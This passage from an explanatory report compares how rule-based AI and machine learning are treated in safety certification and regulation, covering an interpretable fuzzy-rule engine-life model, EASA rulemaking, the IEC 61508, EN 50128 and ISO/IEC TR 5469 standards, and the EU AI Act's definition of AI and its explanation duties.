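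The distinction between LKB and hand-written rules is also hard to draw. The pump's seven rules look like LKB if an inference engine chains them together at run time, but the same policy looks like a conventional program if a programmer writes it as four nested tests. Both versions give the same answer for all sixteen inputs. It would make more sense to base the required evidence on whether engineers can check all the system's behaviour than on which program applies the rules.

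### Readable rules learned from data

A system with readable rules can still count as machine learning. Henry, Dogga and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life*, built a model of 411 rules that predicts how many flights an aircraft engine has left before it fails. The model uses the average readings of 13 sensors during cruise. Its rules are fuzzy, so a condition such as "temperature is high" can be partly true, and the model blends the results of all the rules that apply.

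People fixed the results of 99 rules in advance. One sets the remaining life to zero if the fan or another part on the engine's low-pressure shaft has failed. An engineer could link such a rule to a safety requirement. The program fitted the results of the other 312 rules to data. One of these gives a change of −0.00186 in a measure of compressor efficiency, based on three sensor readings. An auditor can read this rule, but the only justification for the number is the data.

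The model's typical error was 11.5 flights across test engines with all types of fault. When the researchers left one type of fault out of the training data at a time, the error was mostly 10 to 13 flights, but it rose to 19.6 for faults in the fan alone. Cruise readings don't reveal fan damage reliably, so the estimated damage rises too slowly and the model predicts too much remaining life. The rule about a failed shaft doesn't help because it depends on the estimated damage, not the actual damage.

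Neural networks in earlier studies had errors of about 6 to 12.5 flights and 32 to 12,000 times as many adjustable parameters, though those studies used different data and methods. Henry and colleagues designed their rules to be formally verifiable but did not verify them. A successful proof would not fix the problem with the fan, which comes from what the sensors measure.

### Machine learning is ahead in the queue

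EASA is turning its AI guidance into regulation in stages, and the first stage does not cover symbolic AI. On 10 November 2025 the agency published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the rulemaking task and bases it on the 2024 guidance for machine learning. The proposal covers only systems that assist people or work with them and that use supervised learning (from labelled examples) or unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA intends to add knowledge-based and hybrid systems later.

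The comment period closed in March 2026. As of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet published its responses or issued the second proposal, which will apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

The industry's own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, also covers only machine learning. EUROCAE and SAE, a US engineering society, are writing it to describe how to develop the machine-learning parts of an aircraft system. Tan still listed it as a draft in October 2026. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical products, said publication was planned for the end of 2026.

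A company that wants to certify an LKB system as AI in Europe therefore has only a draft concept paper to follow, while a company with a neural network has a proposed regulation and a nearly finished standard. If the first company can present its rules as conventional software, it can use DO-178C, which is much better established. This gives developers a strong incentive to avoid inference engines or to compile the rules into conventional code before certification.

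In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stated the more useful principle that effort should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system. A software tool may therefore not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. The same reasoning would favour a decision diagram with an exhaustive check, but because of the check rather than the diagram's readable tests.

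### Older standards that discourage rule-based AI

Outside aviation, IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a chemical plant. It rates software techniques for each of the four safety integrity levels. The 2010 edition makes no recommendation on "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at level 1 and rates it "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4. A developer may still use the technique but must justify the choice to the assessor. EN 50128, the railway standard, gave the technique the same ratings at those levels. EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and also covers software on board trains.

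Neither IEC 61508 nor EN 50128 distinguishes rules from networks in this entry, though the description in IEC 61508 seems to be about rules. It suggests that AI could help predict and correct faults because developers might derive its rules directly from the specification and check them against it. The modern argument for symbolic AI is similar, yet the technique still got the poor rating.

Despite its broad name, the entry covers only software that reacts flexibly to faults while a system is running. It doesn't directly address a network that detects people on a track, and authorities have still approved railway interlockings made of fixed rules. Assessors treat interlockings as conventional software, for which both standards highly recommend formal methods at the top level. An interlocking and an expert system can therefore receive opposite ratings even when they contain the same kind of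 logic.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, takes a better approach by asking whether existing safety methods can handle a given AI technology. It defines three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review the technology using existing safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary evidence.
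- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody can identify suitable additional methods.

The report combines these classes with usage levels, which describe how the AI affects safety. They range from the most critical use, where AI makes automatic decisions within a safety function, to the least critical, where AI is separated well enough that it can't affect that function. Developers can also use AI as a design tool whose results end up in a safety system.

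These classes don't automatically favour rules. The pump's decision diagram would fit class I, but the pump's neural network might too, since an engineer can check all sixteen inputs. A network that reads camera images could be in class II if tests, monitoring and limits on its authority together provided enough evidence. A first-order rule set that may never finish running could be harder to classify than either network.

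A technical report gives information but does not set requirements. ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 22440 to set requirements on the same subject. ELISA still listed it as a draft in June 2026, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### Which rules the EU's AI Act counts as AI

The European Union's AI Act, which applies to many sectors, covers a rule-based system only if the system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, which explains the Act's definition of AI, includes systems that infer from encoded knowledge but excludes those based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

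People write nearly all the rules in an expert system, so these two statements are difficult to reconcile. The European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on the definition in February 2025. Under them, an early medical expert system counts as AI if it reasons from experts' encoded knowledge to a conclusion about a patient's symptoms, as MYCIN did. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, such as a database that sorts or filters records by fixed criteria, and programs that rely on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and evaluates positions by a fixed formula. It isn't obvious why MYCIN would count as inferring when the chess program doesn't.

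The Act classifies AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Robodebt reclaimed benefits by applying fixed rules, so under the exclusion a similar scheme in Europe would probably not count as AI, and the duties for high-risk systems would not apply. Those duties would apply to a neural network that did the same job, even if it made fewer mistakes. The exclusion is based on how a system produces its output, not on evidence that hand-written rules are safer.

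This exemption doesn't cover learned decision diagrams. A diagram compiled from a random forest applies fixed tests, but a program learned those tests from data. A lender that used one to assess people's creditworthiness would therefore be using a high-risk AI system.

The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly to aircraft and trains, but the Commission and the sectors' regulators must take those duties into account when they write their own rules. EASA made its November 2025 proposal in response to this obligation.

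The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as benefits and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

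### What an inference trace contributes to the legal duties

Three articles of the Act cover most of what people expect from a traceable system. An inference trace helps with each of them but does not fully satisfy any:

| Duty | What a trace provides | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12: automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | The rules or path behind each stored output | Relevant inputs, faults and changes to the system |
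| Article 13: enable the organisation using the system to interpret its output, and provide instructions | The steps that led to one output | Accuracy, limitations, known risks and guidance for human oversight |
| Article 86: explain a decision to the person it affects | The conditions that produced the system's output | The system's role in the decision, and which elements mattered most |

Article 12 requires systems to be able to keep logs, which neural networks can do as well as rule-based systems. Inference traces give a system its clearest advantage under the first part of Article 13, and a similar one under the FDA's criterion that a physician can review the basis for a recommendation. But the instructions must also state the system's accuracy, which cannot be measured from traces without knowing the correct answers. For example, the developers of the Boston amiodarone alert could have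 explained every alert it gave without knowing how many it had failed to give.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on certain high-risk systems if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A raw path through a diagram may include unnecessary tests or omit a second sufficient reason, as with a US credit notice. The path also can't show whether an official considered the result or just approved it.

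Europe's data protection law can apply even when a rule-based system doesn't count as AI. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as poor. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would explain the decision clearly enough, so a rule-based system's complete inference trace could fail to meet the requirement.

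The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. Decision diagrams suit this better than multilayer networks because a program can quickly find the smallest number of inputs that would have to change for a different result. A lender with a suitable diagram could calculate an exact answer for each applicant, though someone would still have to choose realistic changes and explain them in plain words.
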